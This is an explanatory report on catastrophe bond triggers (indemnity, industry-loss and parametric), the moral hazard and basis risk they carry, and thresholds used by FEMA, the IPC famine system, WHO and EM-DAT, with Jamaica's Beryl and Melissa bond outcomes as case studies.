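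Large revisions can matter under either design. PCS raised its loss estimate for Hurricane Helene from about $12.8 billion to $14.6 billion and then $15.3 billion. On the example bond, those revisions would have raised the payout from about $56 million to $92 million and then to the full $100 million. A bond with a step at $12 billion would have paid in full from the first estimate, which would have been easier to administer. With the step at $14 billion, investors would have lost nothing at the first estimate and $100 million after the first revision.

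Jamaica's bond combines the two designs, with a step up to its 30% minimum payout and a sliding scale above that. The minimum ensures that any payout is large enough to be useful to the government.

### Why a sponsor might take less care

Indemnity triggers reduce basis risk, but the case for always using them is weaker because the sponsor has considerable influence over its own losses. It chooses which houses to insure, how strictly to inspect them, and how carefully to examine claims. When investors pay for the losses, the sponsor has less reason to keep them down, a problem economists call moral hazard.

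To see how much the trigger matters, suppose a hurricane has caused the same insurer $260 million of losses and the industry $12 billion. The insurer could prevent $20 million of water damage by spending $5 million on emergency roof covers and faster inspections.

| | Indemnity bond | Industry-loss bond | Parametric bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims avoided | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
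| Cost of the work | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Reduction in the bond's payout | $20 million | $0.4 million | None |
| Insurer's net gain | −$5 million | $14.6 million | $15 million |

The work costs the insurer $5 million and reduces its losses by $20 million, a net saving of $15 million. With the indemnity bond, the investors get the full $20 million, so the insurer ends up $5 million worse off. With the parametric bond, the insurer keeps the $20 million. The industry-loss bond is nearly as good for the insurer, because $20 million hardly changes an industry total of $12 billion.

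The same arithmetic applies to inflated claims. An extra $20 million of reported losses would bring the insurer $20 million from the indemnity bond and $0.4 million from the industry-loss bond. The latter is two cents per dollar, which matches the insurer's 2% market share because the parties sized the bond to fit that share. An insurer with 30% of the market and a bond to match would gain 30 cents per dollar, or more if PCS scaled up its figures to account for companies that hadn't reported. Cummins and colleagues recognise that a large insurer might manipulate an index in this way, but they consider the danger small because few insurers have a large enough share.

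Doherty and Mahul put the argument in general terms. Let *y* be the sponsor's loss, *x* the measurement used as a trigger, *s*(*x*, *y*) the payout, and *w*₀ the sponsor's starting wealth. It ends up with

*w* = *w*₀ − *y* + *s*(*x*, *y*)

If the sponsor reduces its loss *y* by a dollar, the payout *s* falls by ∂*s*/∂*y* dollars, and the sponsor keeps the remaining 1 − ∂*s*/∂*y*. Within the range covered by a full indemnity bond, ∂*s*/∂*y* equals 1, so the sponsor keeps nothing. If the payout depends only on *x*, and the sponsor can't affect *x*, ∂*s*/∂*y* is zero and the sponsor keeps the whole dollar.

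Earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström had concentrated on extra measurements that indicate how much care somebody has taken. An insurer might use a customer's credit score, for example, if people with good scores also looked after their houses. Doherty and Mahul show that a measurement unrelated to care can also be useful if it is closely related to the damage. An earthquake's strength doesn't depend on whether Oriental Land had reinforced its buildings, but stronger earthquakes usually do more damage. Linking the payout to the earthquake's strength can therefore reduce the company's risk without reducing its incentive to reinforce the buildings. Linking it to a measurement unrelated to both care and damage would only add risk.

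Parametric triggers have this advantage because the sponsor cannot change the measurement. An AI company that tests its own models can influence the result, so a capability threshold has the basis risk of a parametric trigger but not its main protection against self-interest.

Indemnity bonds leave the sponsor some reason to be careful. In the example, the sponsor bears the first $200 million of losses and everything above $300 million. In the spring it doesn't know whether its losses for the year will fall in the covered range, so it still gains from insuring sturdier houses. The incentive is weakest after a storm, once the sponsor knows that investors will cover the next dollar of claims. Reputation also gives sponsors a reason to be careful, at least if they expect to sell more bonds to the same investors.

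Some contracts try to restore the missing incentive. GARP (2025) describes Cape Lookout Re, an indemnity bond for an association that insures property on the North Carolina coast. When storm losses stay low, the bond's "resilience trigger" requires investors to help pay for stronger roofs, which benefit them too. However, the trigger does little to prevent careless handling of claims after a hurricane.

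### Choosing which risk to keep

Doherty (1997) describes a trade-off among three risks. Traditional reinsurance has little basis risk, but it exposes the reinsurer to moral hazard and the insurer to the risk that the reinsurer can't pay. Bonds and similar contracts can reduce both problems, usually in exchange for some basis risk. Doherty advises finding the cheapest combination for each sponsor, so the best trigger may differ from one sponsor to another.

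A parametric trigger also saves the expense of assessing claims, as the economist Picard notes, and investors don't have to watch how the sponsor runs its business. But a physical measurement can be a very poor indicator of damage. Artemis' *Basis Risk* gives the examples of a weak but very wet storm that causes enormous floods without meeting a wind trigger, and a strong hurricane that triggers a payout even though the sponsor has no losses.

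In the pricing model in *Pricing default-risky CAT bonds with moral hazard and basis risk*, moral hazard and basis risk both substantially lower a bond's price. The sponsor then has to offer investors a higher return, so it may pay for the risk of moral hazard even if it intends to behave perfectly.

Cummins and colleagues (2000) used a hurricane model from Applied Insurance Research, a modelling firm, to examine how much basis risk a sponsor has to accept. They used each insurer's exposure in each county to simulate 10,000 years of hurricane losses for 255 insurers, which together covered 93% of the insured value of Florida homes. For each insurer, they compared protection that paid according to its own losses with protection based on a statewide loss index and protection based on separate indices for four parts of Florida.

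Their main measure was how much each contract reduced the variance of the insurer's losses (how widely those losses vary). They divided the reduction from an index-based contract by the reduction from a contract based on the insurer's own losses. A score of 100% would mean the index-based contract reduced the variance just as much as the other contract.

One insurer, whose policies were spread across Florida in about the same pattern as the industry's, scored 91% with the statewide index and 96% with the regional ones. A second insurer had 92% of its exposure in two of the four regions, and it scored 23% with the statewide index and 97% with the regional ones. The statewide index was nearly useless to the second insurer because a hurricane elsewhere in Florida could raise the index without causing the insurer many claims.

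The regional indices scored at least 90% for 152 of the 255 insurers, and those 152 insured almost 94% of the property in the sample. *The basis risk of catastrophic-loss index securities* (Cummins, Lalonde and Phillips, 2004) concludes that insurers in the larger half of the market could do almost as well with regional indices as with contracts on their own losses. Most insurers in the smallest quarter would face significant basis risk. So the usual objection to index triggers is much weaker for a large, well-spread insurer than for a small local one, which is also less able to survive a missed payment.

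These results probably make the indices look somewhat better than they would be in practice. The data recorded exposure by county, so they missed differences between insurers in the same county, such as having more houses near the beach or slower claims staff. The parametric index in the 2000 paper calls for more caution. A storm's central pressure, forward speed, size and place of landfall explained over 90% of the variation in damage across 867 hurricanes, but those hurricanes were simulated too. Applied Insurance Research's model had calculated the damage from the storms' physical features, so a strong relationship between them is not very surprising.

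A sponsor can also combine triggers. *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance* analyses an insurer that buys protection based on an index, then a second contract covering some of the gap between the index payout and its real losses. If the index contract has no transaction costs and its payout moves at least somewhat in line with the insurer's losses, the insurer always buys some of it. The result depends heavily on transaction costs, which real contracts do have. Doherty and Mahul observed that insurers already used bonds alongside ordinary reinsurance, so that each partly made up for the other's weakness.

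### The shift towards indemnity triggers in 2026

Sponsors have increasingly chosen the close match. Evans (2026), in *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage*, reports that indemnity bonds rose from 67.5% of new issues by value in 2022 to 75.6% in 2025 and almost 78% in 2026, as of September. The second quarter of 2026, the largest quarter on record, was more lopsided still. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) divides it as follows, with a tranche being a slice of a bond that has its own terms:

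| Trigger | Value issued | Share | Tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | $9.2 billion | 81% | 55 |
| Industry loss | Just over $1.7 billion | 15% | 17 |
| Parametric | $360 million | Just over 3% | 3 |
| Industry loss and parametric together | $50 million | Less than 1% | 1 |

The triggers for another $23 million of private deals are unknown. Artemis lists no modelled-loss bonds at all.

The 81% share may not hold for the full year. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026) gives the same share for the whole first half, up from 79% in the first half of 2025. But the share for all of 2025 fell to about 76%, and the September figure suggests a similar fall in 2026. Indemnity bonds also tend to be bigger, so they made up a much smaller share of the second quarter's tranches (69%) than of the money raised.

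Single quarters can mislead in the other direction too. In the last quarter of 2023, the share of industry-loss bonds rose to 29%, while the indemnity share fell to 67% from 75% a year earlier. Walkers then described industry-loss bonds as increasingly popular, but the shift did not become a trend.

Parametric bonds fell from 34% of the market's new issues in 2006 to 0.7% in 2014, then recovered to 15% in part of 2015, according to Artemis. Figures for all outstanding bonds change more slowly because they include several years of deals. Indemnity bonds made up 51% of outstanding bonds in the early 2010s, according to Swiss Re data reported by Artemis, and 59% in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Q3 2017 Bermuda ILS Market Report* (2018).

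Artemis attributes the latest rise mainly to a change in who is selling bonds. More primary insurers, which sell policies directly to households and businesses, now use them as part of their reinsurance. These insurers often buy reinsurance in layers, and an indemnity bond can fill a layer without leaving gaps. Several large national insurers also issued bonds in 2026, including State Farm, whose deal was worth $1.5 billion. Twelve sponsors entered the market for the first time in the first half of the year, another record.

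Reinsurers have tended to choose industry-loss triggers instead. In 2018, Artemis found that every reinsurer that had issued a bond that year to protect itself had used one, whereas the sponsors using indemnity triggers were seeking ordinary reinsurance. A reinsurer with business from many insurers probably has losses closer to the industry's, so it has less basis risk. If primary insurers become a larger share of sponsors, the share of bonds with indemnity triggers will rise even if no sponsor switches triggers.

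Investors also had to accept indemnity triggers. Artemis reported that they can now assess indemnity bonds better than they once could, and that these bonds have tended to offer higher yields. Plentiful capital also helped sponsors in 2026. Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* reports that large reinsurance buyers used their market power to get broader cover. Some bond sponsors probably used theirs to get the trigger they preferred, although the rise in indemnity bonds began before the recent fall in prices.

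So the market's preference is weak evidence that moral hazard is unimportant. It shows that investors will accept the risk at current prices while they have a lot of money to invest. They might become more selective if sponsors' claims after a hurricane were much higher than expected.

Governments have mostly stayed with parametric triggers. The $360 million of parametric bonds in the second quarter equals the combined size of the deals for Jamaica, the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan. A government that needs to clear roads and house people can't easily use an indemnity bond, because many of its costs never appear as insurance claims and it may not know the total for years.

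## How disaster and health agencies define an emergency

Once a storm meets a catastrophe bond's trigger, investors have to pay, even if the sponsor doesn't need the money. Public agencies usually have more discretion. The US government compares disaster damage with a dollar amount per resident, but the President can ignore the result. Famine analysts have to apply three numerical tests, while the World Health Organization (WHO) has no casualty threshold for declaring an international emergency.

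### The route to a US major disaster declaration

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law in the United States, reserves major disaster declarations for events too severe for a state and its local governments to handle alone. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 28,469 incidents that states and localities dealt with in fiscal 2025. Governors declared an emergency or disaster 439 times that year, and the President declared 61 major disasters.

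Local and state officials first estimate the damage. A governor who thinks the state needs federal help can ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to inspect the damage with those officials, which can take weeks. The governor then sends a request, normally within 30 days of the incident, describing the damage and showing that the state has activated its emergency plan. FEMA recommends an answer, but only the President can approve or deny the request.

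The two main kinds of aid are Public Assistance, which pays for debris removal, emergency work and repairs to public facilities, and Individual Assistance, which helps households. A governor can request either or both, and FEMA uses different measures to judge requests for each.

### Dollars per resident

For Public Assistance, FEMA gives most weight to the estimated cost divided by the state's population. It compares the result with a threshold called the statewide per capita indicator, which stayed at $1 from 1986 until FEMA began adjusting it for inflation in 1999. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists it at $1.11 for fiscal 2004 and $1.89 for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it was $1.94.

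Delaware had 989,948 people in the 2020 census, so its threshold for fiscal 2026 was

989,948 × $1.94 ≈ $1.92 million

After a winter storm in February 2026, officials estimated $4,037,306 of eligible costs in Delaware, or $4.08 per resident, more than twice the statewide indicator. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* set the county indicator at $4.86 for the same year. Costs came to $6.54 per resident in Kent County and $10.58 in Sussex County, but only 50 cents in New Castle County, where more than half the state's residents live. In May the President declared a major disaster and approved Public Assistance only for Kent and Sussex.

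The same damage can therefore qualify in one state and fall far short in another. California, with about 39.5 million people, would have needed nearly $77 million in damage. If a tornado did $20 million of damage to public property in a California county of 50,000 people, the cost would be $400 per county resident but about 51 cents per state resident.

Under eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, FEMA has to consider extreme local damage even if the statewide figure is low. The regulation also sets a minimum of $1 million in damage, on the assumption that even the least populous state could afford that much. Inflation has made the minimum redundant for states, since even Wyoming, with about 577,000 people, had a threshold of $1.1 million in fiscal 2026. It still matters for small territories such as Guam.

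Some of the other factors deal with incentives. FEMA subtracts any insurance that was in force or that the law required, so a state can't improve its chances by not buying compulsory cover. It also gives credit for mitigation, because a state that had strengthened its buildings might otherwise lose federal aid when the work kept its damage below the indicator.

FEMA also looks at the state's other disasters over the previous 12 months, and may take into account that several storms, each too small to qualify alone, can together exhaust a state's budget.

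The federal government normally pays 75% of Public Assistance costs, but FEMA can recommend up to 90% for the worst disasters, which must meet a much higher threshold. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets this threshold at $189 per resident, or about $187 million for Delaware.

For the main programme of Individual Assistance, FEMA compares the cost of helping households with the state's total taxable resources, a Treasury estimate of the income the state could tax:

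ratio = estimated cost of aid ÷ taxable resources in millions of dollars

After storms in August 2025, Wisconsin had an estimated cost of $33.1 million and taxable resources of $461,100 million, a ratio of $71.9 per million. FEMA's guidance sets no minimum ratio for approval, but it reports that between 2008 and 2016, states received this aid 85% of the time when the ratio was above 25, 45% of the time when it was between 10 and 25, and 10% of the time when it was below 10. A governor can use these figures to estimate the odds of approval, but only if Presidents keep deciding as they did before.

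### The President's discretion

The Stafford Act forbids the government to exclude an area from aid solely because of an arithmetic formula based on income or population, so FEMA can't treat its indicator as a strict minimum. Exceeding the indicator also doesn't entitle a state to aid.

For a long time the indicator was still a good guide. FEMA found that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014 had exceeded it. That count covers only approvals, so it doesn't show how often Presidents refused states that had exceeded the indicator. The Congressional Research Service finds that since January 2025, states with costs above the indicator have not consistently received declarations or Public Assistance.

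Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island also had severe winter weather in February 2026, with costs above the indicator. President Trump rejected all four requests that summer, according to a running list kept by the Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of his disaster policy. Individual Assistance has been just as hard to predict. Wisconsin received it with a ratio of 71.9, while Illinois, with a ratio of 71 for storms in the same month, did not.

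By September 2026 the group had counted at least 30 rejections, 17 to Democratic governors, eight to Republican governors and five to tribal governments. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) covers an Associated Press analysis that also found a disproportionate effect on Democratic-led states. Delaware, Wisconsin and Illinois all had Democratic governors, but these counts don't establish why any one request failed. They do make the indicator much less useful for planning. *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) reports that states are unsure what support they can count on.

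### The FEMA Review Council's proposals

President Trump set up the FEMA Review Council in January 2025 to examine the agency, and it approved its final report on May 7, 2026. The council recommended raising the statewide indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, according to law firm Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act*. The increase would account for inflation between 1986 and 1999, which FEMA had left out (NSDA, *FEMA Review Council Releases Report*, 2026). The new figure is roughly the original $1 at today's prices. Under it, Delaware's threshold would have been $2.96 million, and its February storm would still have qualified.

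An increase already had support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2012 that the indicator had lagged behind both prices and incomes. Cameron Hamilton, a former acting head of FEMA, testified in 2025 that the low indicator discouraged states from preparing and buying insurance. *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (Ors, 2026) reports that supporters of the council's proposal say it would direct federal aid towards truly catastrophic events and encourage states to take more responsibility.

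Ors, of the National League of Cities, warns that small and rural communities could find it harder to qualify. Rural counties made up almost two-thirds of the counties in major disaster declarations from 2016 to 2025, according to Brookings' *How do rural communities fit into FEMA's disaster response and recovery?* (2026), and they are more likely to lack money and staff. If Delaware had a disaster just below the new threshold, it could lose about $2.2 million in federal aid at the usual 75% share. A state could absorb that loss fairly easily, but a small county that had to cover it might not be able to.

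Raising the indicator would probably save only a modest amount, because the catastrophic disasters that receive most of the money would still qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025) reports that FEMA committed about $33 billion to catastrophic disasters in fiscal 2024 and $5 billion to all the others. The stronger argument for raising the indicator is that FEMA could concentrate its staff on the worst disasters.

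In a draft memo in April 2025, Hamilton had proposed a far larger increase of 400%. Taken literally, this would have raised the indicator from $1.89 to $9.45, more than double the cost per resident of Delaware's storm. Recalculations of past disasters suggest that most would have fallen short of the higher threshold.

The council also wants to change how FEMA pays. FEMA now assesses damage site by site and reimburses states and local governments for approved work. Under the proposed system, RAPID, states would receive a lump sum based on the number of people affected and on physical measurements such as wind speed, flood depth or earthquake magnitude. The money would reach state treasuries within 30 days of a declaration. The federal share would range from 50% to 75%, depending on the state's performance.

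RAPID's main attraction is speed. Glenn Youngkin, a former governor of Virginia who sat on the council, told its final meeting that the recommendations would speed up federal money and reduce bureaucracy, CBS News reported. Like parametric bonds, RAPID would also let a state that had reinforced its bridges keep the full benefit of the work.

But states would bear the basis risk, which is the risk that a payment doesn't match the actual loss. Two towns with the same population and the same wind speed can have very different repair bills. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) describes the parametric approach as controversial among disaster experts, some of whom think the existing checks help prevent misuse of public money. KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) notes that states would do much more of the work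 of overseeing contracts and preparing for audits. Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) says some earlier awards based on large initial estimates led to delays and cost overruns.

RAPID would be less automatic than a parametric bond because payment would follow a declaration, and the council proposed no limit on the President's discretion to refuse one. The measurements would determine only how much a state received after a declaration.

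Little of this has taken effect. FEMA raised the indicator to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, but this was the ordinary 3.4% adjustment for inflation, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). FEMA could change its criteria without Congress, but many of the changes to grants would probably need legislation. The main House bill has no parametric trigger and was still waiting for a floor vote in July, according to *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026).

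Hamilton returned in August as FEMA's permanent head. In November he told a House panel that he hoped to make significant changes but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026). FEMA withdrew an earlier plan after objections to its 2016 and 2017 proposals, and a later plan to raise the indicator stalled.

### Three tests for famine

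Delaware's storm was a major disaster at $4 million of damage. The threshold for famine is vastly more severe. UN agencies, governments and aid groups compare hunger crises using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases. Under the IPC's technical manual, an area is in famine, the highest phase, when it meets all three of these tests:

| Test | Level for famine |
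|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
| Child malnutrition | At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height |
| Deaths | At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease |

For children under five, the equivalent death rate is four in every 10,000 a day. Individual households can be in the highest phase, which the IPC calls "catastrophe" for households, even when the area as a whole is not in famine.

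Two deaths per 10,000 may sound low, but it means 20 deaths a day in a city of 100,000. Over a year, that rate would kill about 7.3% of the population, roughly ten times the world's normal death rate. Analysts calculate it from surveys as

death rate = deaths ÷ (people × days) × 10,000

Suppose surveyors visit households with 4,000 members in total and find that 72 of them have died of hunger or disease in the past 90 days. That is a rate of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day. With only 72 deaths, chance alone gives a margin of error from about 1.5 to 2.5, so the survey can't establish whether the area has crossed the threshold, and analysts have to weigh it against other evidence.

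Surveyors may be unable to visit an area during a war. The IPC therefore allows a classification of famine "with reasonable evidence" if there is clear evidence for two of the tests and analysts conclude that the area has probably met the third. Analysts can also measure children's upper arms instead of their weight and height, with a threshold of 15%, which became one of the points in dispute after the IPC found famine in Gaza in 2025.

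Before the IPC publishes a famine finding, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts checks whether the data are reliable and support the conclusion. National governments often take part in IPC analyses and may not want to admit to a famine, while aid groups may hope that a finding will bring in donations. The committee's review gives some protection against both biases.

An area qualifies as in famine only when people are already dying at an exceptional rate, which makes the finding hard to dismiss but also late. Donors who want to prevent famine have to act on the lower phases or on the IPC's projections, and even a finding of famine doesn't oblige anyone to send food.

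### WHO's emergency declarations

The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition does not use a death count, which would work badly as a first alarm for a new infectious disease because the number can be small when there is still time to contain it.

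The process normally begins with a report from a country. Four diseases are on a list that governments must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. A single case is enough. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
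- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The treaty gives examples to guide the answers but sets no threshold number of cases or deaths.

WHO's director-general decides whether a reported event is an international emergency, after considering information from the affected country, the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the advice of a committee of outside experts. The committee's advice isn't binding. In July 2022, most of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

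When WHO declared an emergency over the new coronavirus on January 30, 2020, fewer than 200 people were known to have died, none of them outside China. A threshold of a thousand deaths would have delayed the declaration. But because WHO relies on judgement, governments can't tell in advance what will qualify, and critics can accuse it of acting too early, as they did over influenza in 2009, or too late.

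Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be communicable and already meet the test for an international emergency. It must also have spread widely within several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of meeting any of these three conditions counts as meeting it. The disease must also require faster and more extensive international action, involving the whole of government and society.

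The new level still has no numerical threshold, and because a high risk is enough, the director-general doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. At both levels, WHO can issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel or surveillance, but governments don't have to follow them.

### A low threshold for counting

EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, has a much lower threshold because its purpose is to keep records. It includes a disaster if at least one of the following applies:

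- Ten or more people died.
- At least 100 people were affected.
- A government declared a state of emergency or appealed for international help.

EM-DAT can list a flood that drives 100 people from their homes alongside an earthquake that kills 100,000. Including small events helps researchers, who can exclude them later but can't study events that nobody recorded. It also makes the number of disasters in EM-DAT a poor measure of the number of catastrophes.

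The rule looks purely numerical except for the last criterion, which depends on political decisions. If one government declares emergencies readily and its neighbour rarely does, the database may include a storm in the first country and omit a similar one in the second.

### Numbers and judgement

| System | Numbers | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US major disaster | Costs per resident guide FEMA's recommendation | The President decides | Federal aid |
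| IPC famine | An area must meet three tests | Analysts and a review committee assess the evidence | No automatic aid |
| WHO emergency | None for deaths or cases | The director-general decides, after expert advice | Non-binding recommendations |
| EM-DAT | Any one criterion is enough | Researchers reconcile conflicting reports | An entry in a database |

The US indicator is the easiest of these numbers to calculate, but it constrains the final decision least. Famine analysts have much worse data, but they can't ignore a low death rate just because an official wants to declare a famine. How much a threshold constrains a decision depends on whether the decision-maker has to follow it, so the threshold's precision is a poor guide.

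Governments have a reason to avoid binding thresholds for funding. Investors in a catastrophe bond can accept an automatic trigger because they know the most they can lose. But if damage above $2.01 per resident guaranteed federal aid, the government would have to pay for every qualifying disaster, regardless of how many there were or how much they cost.

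## When automatic triggers paid and when they did not

With an automatic trigger, a government doesn't have to plead for help after a disaster, but a contract whose trigger matches losses poorly is hard to correct. Jamaica's hurricane bond paid for one storm but not for another. The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing for Ebola and paid for COVID-19 only in April 2020. Malawi received money for a drought only after its insurer agreed to redo the calculation.

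These cases show how triggers fail, but they are poor evidence of how often, because most became well known through complaints. In October 2026, CCRIF, a risk pool for the Caribbean and Central America, was due to pay Panama $17.4 million after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake (Evans, 2026, *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake*). Payments like that rarely lead to long inquiries, and neither do storms that trigger nothing and do little damage. Any estimate of the failure rate would have to count these events too.

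### Jamaica and Hurricane Beryl

Jamaica bought $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons through its second catastrophe bond in April 2024, two months before Hurricane Beryl formed. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* put the chance of any payout at 2.34% a year, or about once in 43 years. Donors had paid for the first bond, but this time the government paid the premium itself. Investors received 7% a year, about $10.5 million, for taking the risk.

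On July 3 Beryl's centre passed just south of Jamaica and crossed two of the 19 boxes on the map for the country's catastrophe bond. For the bond to pay, the storm's pressure had to be 950 millibars or lower in one box, or 940 or lower in the other. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* gives readings of 959 millibars when the storm was closest, then 961 and 965 as it weakened. Lower pressure usually means stronger winds, so Beryl was too weak to meet either threshold, and the bond did not pay.

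Jamaica only narrowly missed a payout. A neighbouring box had a trigger level of 960 millibars, which Beryl would have met at its closest approach. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, finds that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

*Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025), the US National Hurricane Center's final report, put the storm's winds at 90 to 95 knots, or about 104 to 109 mph, when it passed Jamaica, which is Category 2. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) had called Beryl a Category 4 storm, one of the strongest ever to hit Jamaica, and argued that the missing payment had severely hampered the recovery. Forecasters had reported winds of 140 mph as Beryl approached, so a trigger that used the wind speeds reported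 at the time could have relied on a figure some 30 mph too high.

Meenan argues that the bond worked as intended. Beryl caused about $200 million of damage and losses, or 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP, which made it roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Jamaica can expect a storm like that about every five years, but it bought the bond for much rarer disasters. Twenty-five years is a short record, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the five-year estimate were badly off.

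Meenan's other arguments are weaker. One is that Jamaica had enough money from other sources to cover the government's costs, which were between $85 million and $200 million. CCRIF paid $26.9 million, including the $16.6 million that CCRIF (2024) calculated for wind and storm surge, and Jamaica could have borrowed another $207 million from the Inter-American Development Bank. That is a good defence of Jamaica's overall strategy, but it has little to do with the trigger, and Jamaica would have had to repay the loan. Meenan also notes that the finance ministry said it never expected every storm to trigger every instrument, but the ministry had just bought the bond and was unlikely to say otherwise.

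The Bretton Woods Project is on firmer ground when it points out that governments face a trade-off between the price of a bond and its chance of paying. Jamaica could have bought a bond that covered storms like Beryl, but it would have cost more. How much more depends on the market, as the terms of the World Bank's 2026 replacement show:

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
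| Chance of any payout, per year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Average payout, as a share of the cover, per year | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Premium rate, per year | 7% | 6.75% |
| Premium for each $1 of average payout | $4.67 | $2.72 |

Jamaica's new bond was much more likely to pay out than its previous one and carried a slightly lower rate, even though investors had just lost all their money on the previous bond. Rates had fallen across the catastrophe bond market between the two issues. A government that has to buy cover when investors are nervous may get a stricter trigger for reasons unrelated to its weather.

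### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa was a much clearer case. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated the storm's central pressure at 892 millibars when it came ashore in southwestern Jamaica on October 28, 2025. The bond would pay the full $150 million if a storm entered any box with a central pressure below 900 millibars, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. Payouts from several boxes could also be added together, and Melissa was still at about 921 millibars when it left the north coast, so Jamaica would probably have received the full amount even without the reading below 900.

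The government said within two days that Melissa had triggered the bond, but it didn't yet know how much it would get (The Gleaner, *Cat bond triggered*, 2025). AIR Worldwide, the outside firm that had modelled the bond's risk, then checked the storm's pressure and path, and on November 7 the World Bank (2025) confirmed a full payout. Jamaica received the money on December 1, 34 days after landfall (World Bank, *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane*, 2025).

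WBRZ's *Hurricane Melissa solidified in the history books* reports that the National Hurricane Center later revised the landfall pressure to 897 millibars in its post-season report. That left only three millibars to spare. By then Jamaica had had the money for months. Some older bonds waited for the final, reanalysed track, which could take weeks, according to Artemis. Jamaica's bond used the centre's working data instead, so both sides accepted a small risk that the payout would be based on a wrong reading.

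| | Beryl | Melissa |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure near or over Jamaica | 959 to 965 millibars | 892 millibars at landfall |
| Level that mattered | 950 and 940 in the boxes it crossed | Below 900 in any box for a full payout |
| Damage | About $200 million (1.1% of GDP), including lost revenue | $8.8 billion (41% of GDP), physical damage only |
| Bond payout | Nothing | $150 million |
| CCRIF payout | $26.9 million | $91.9 million |

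Even the full payout was small next to the damage. The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, of which the bond covered about 1.7%. A later estimate, in Caribbean Today's *IDB*, put physical and economic damage together at $12.2 billion. Dana Morris Dixon, the information minister, said the bond and Jamaica's other funds "will never be enough", according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025). The hurricane also killed 45 people in Jamaica and 95 across the region, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

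A different trigger wouldn't have helped, because the bond had already paid its maximum. Jamaica would have needed a bigger bond, and $1 billion of cover at the 2024 rate would have cost $70 million a year. If Beryl, the milder storm, had passed 15 kilometres farther north and done the same damage, the minimum payout would have covered over 20% of it, a far larger share than the maximum payout covered after the more severe storm.

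Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister counted the bond as part of $662 million in quick disaster finance. The rest was $91 million from CCRIF, $37 million of the government's own reserves, and up to $384 million of credit. More than half of the total was therefore credit, and Jamaica would have to repay whatever it borrowed.

### What Jamaica did with the money

Jamaica's chief fiscal economist said in October 2026 that the payout went towards restoring electricity (Evans, 2026, *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration*). The government had lent $150 million to the island's power company, Jamaica Public Service (JPS), to speed up repairs. If JPS repays the loan, Jamaica can use the money again.

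JPS had told the government that it could not restore power before April or May 2026 without help, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Jamaican gov't to loan JPS US$150 million to fast-track full electricity restoration*. Energy minister Daryl Vaz announced the loan on November 25, before the bond money arrived. Jamaica Observer's *Power play* (2025) reported that JPS expected to spend about $75 million a month. Negotiations lasted until around December 8, when Vaz said the loan would pay for another 300 line workers and their equipment, according to The Gleaner's *Government signs off on US$150m JPS loan* (2025).

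Jamaica's treasury had the bond money about a week before the loan was ready. If the bond had paid more slowly, the government could probably have borrowed for a few weeks. A fast trigger is also less useful if the government hasn't planned how to spend the money.

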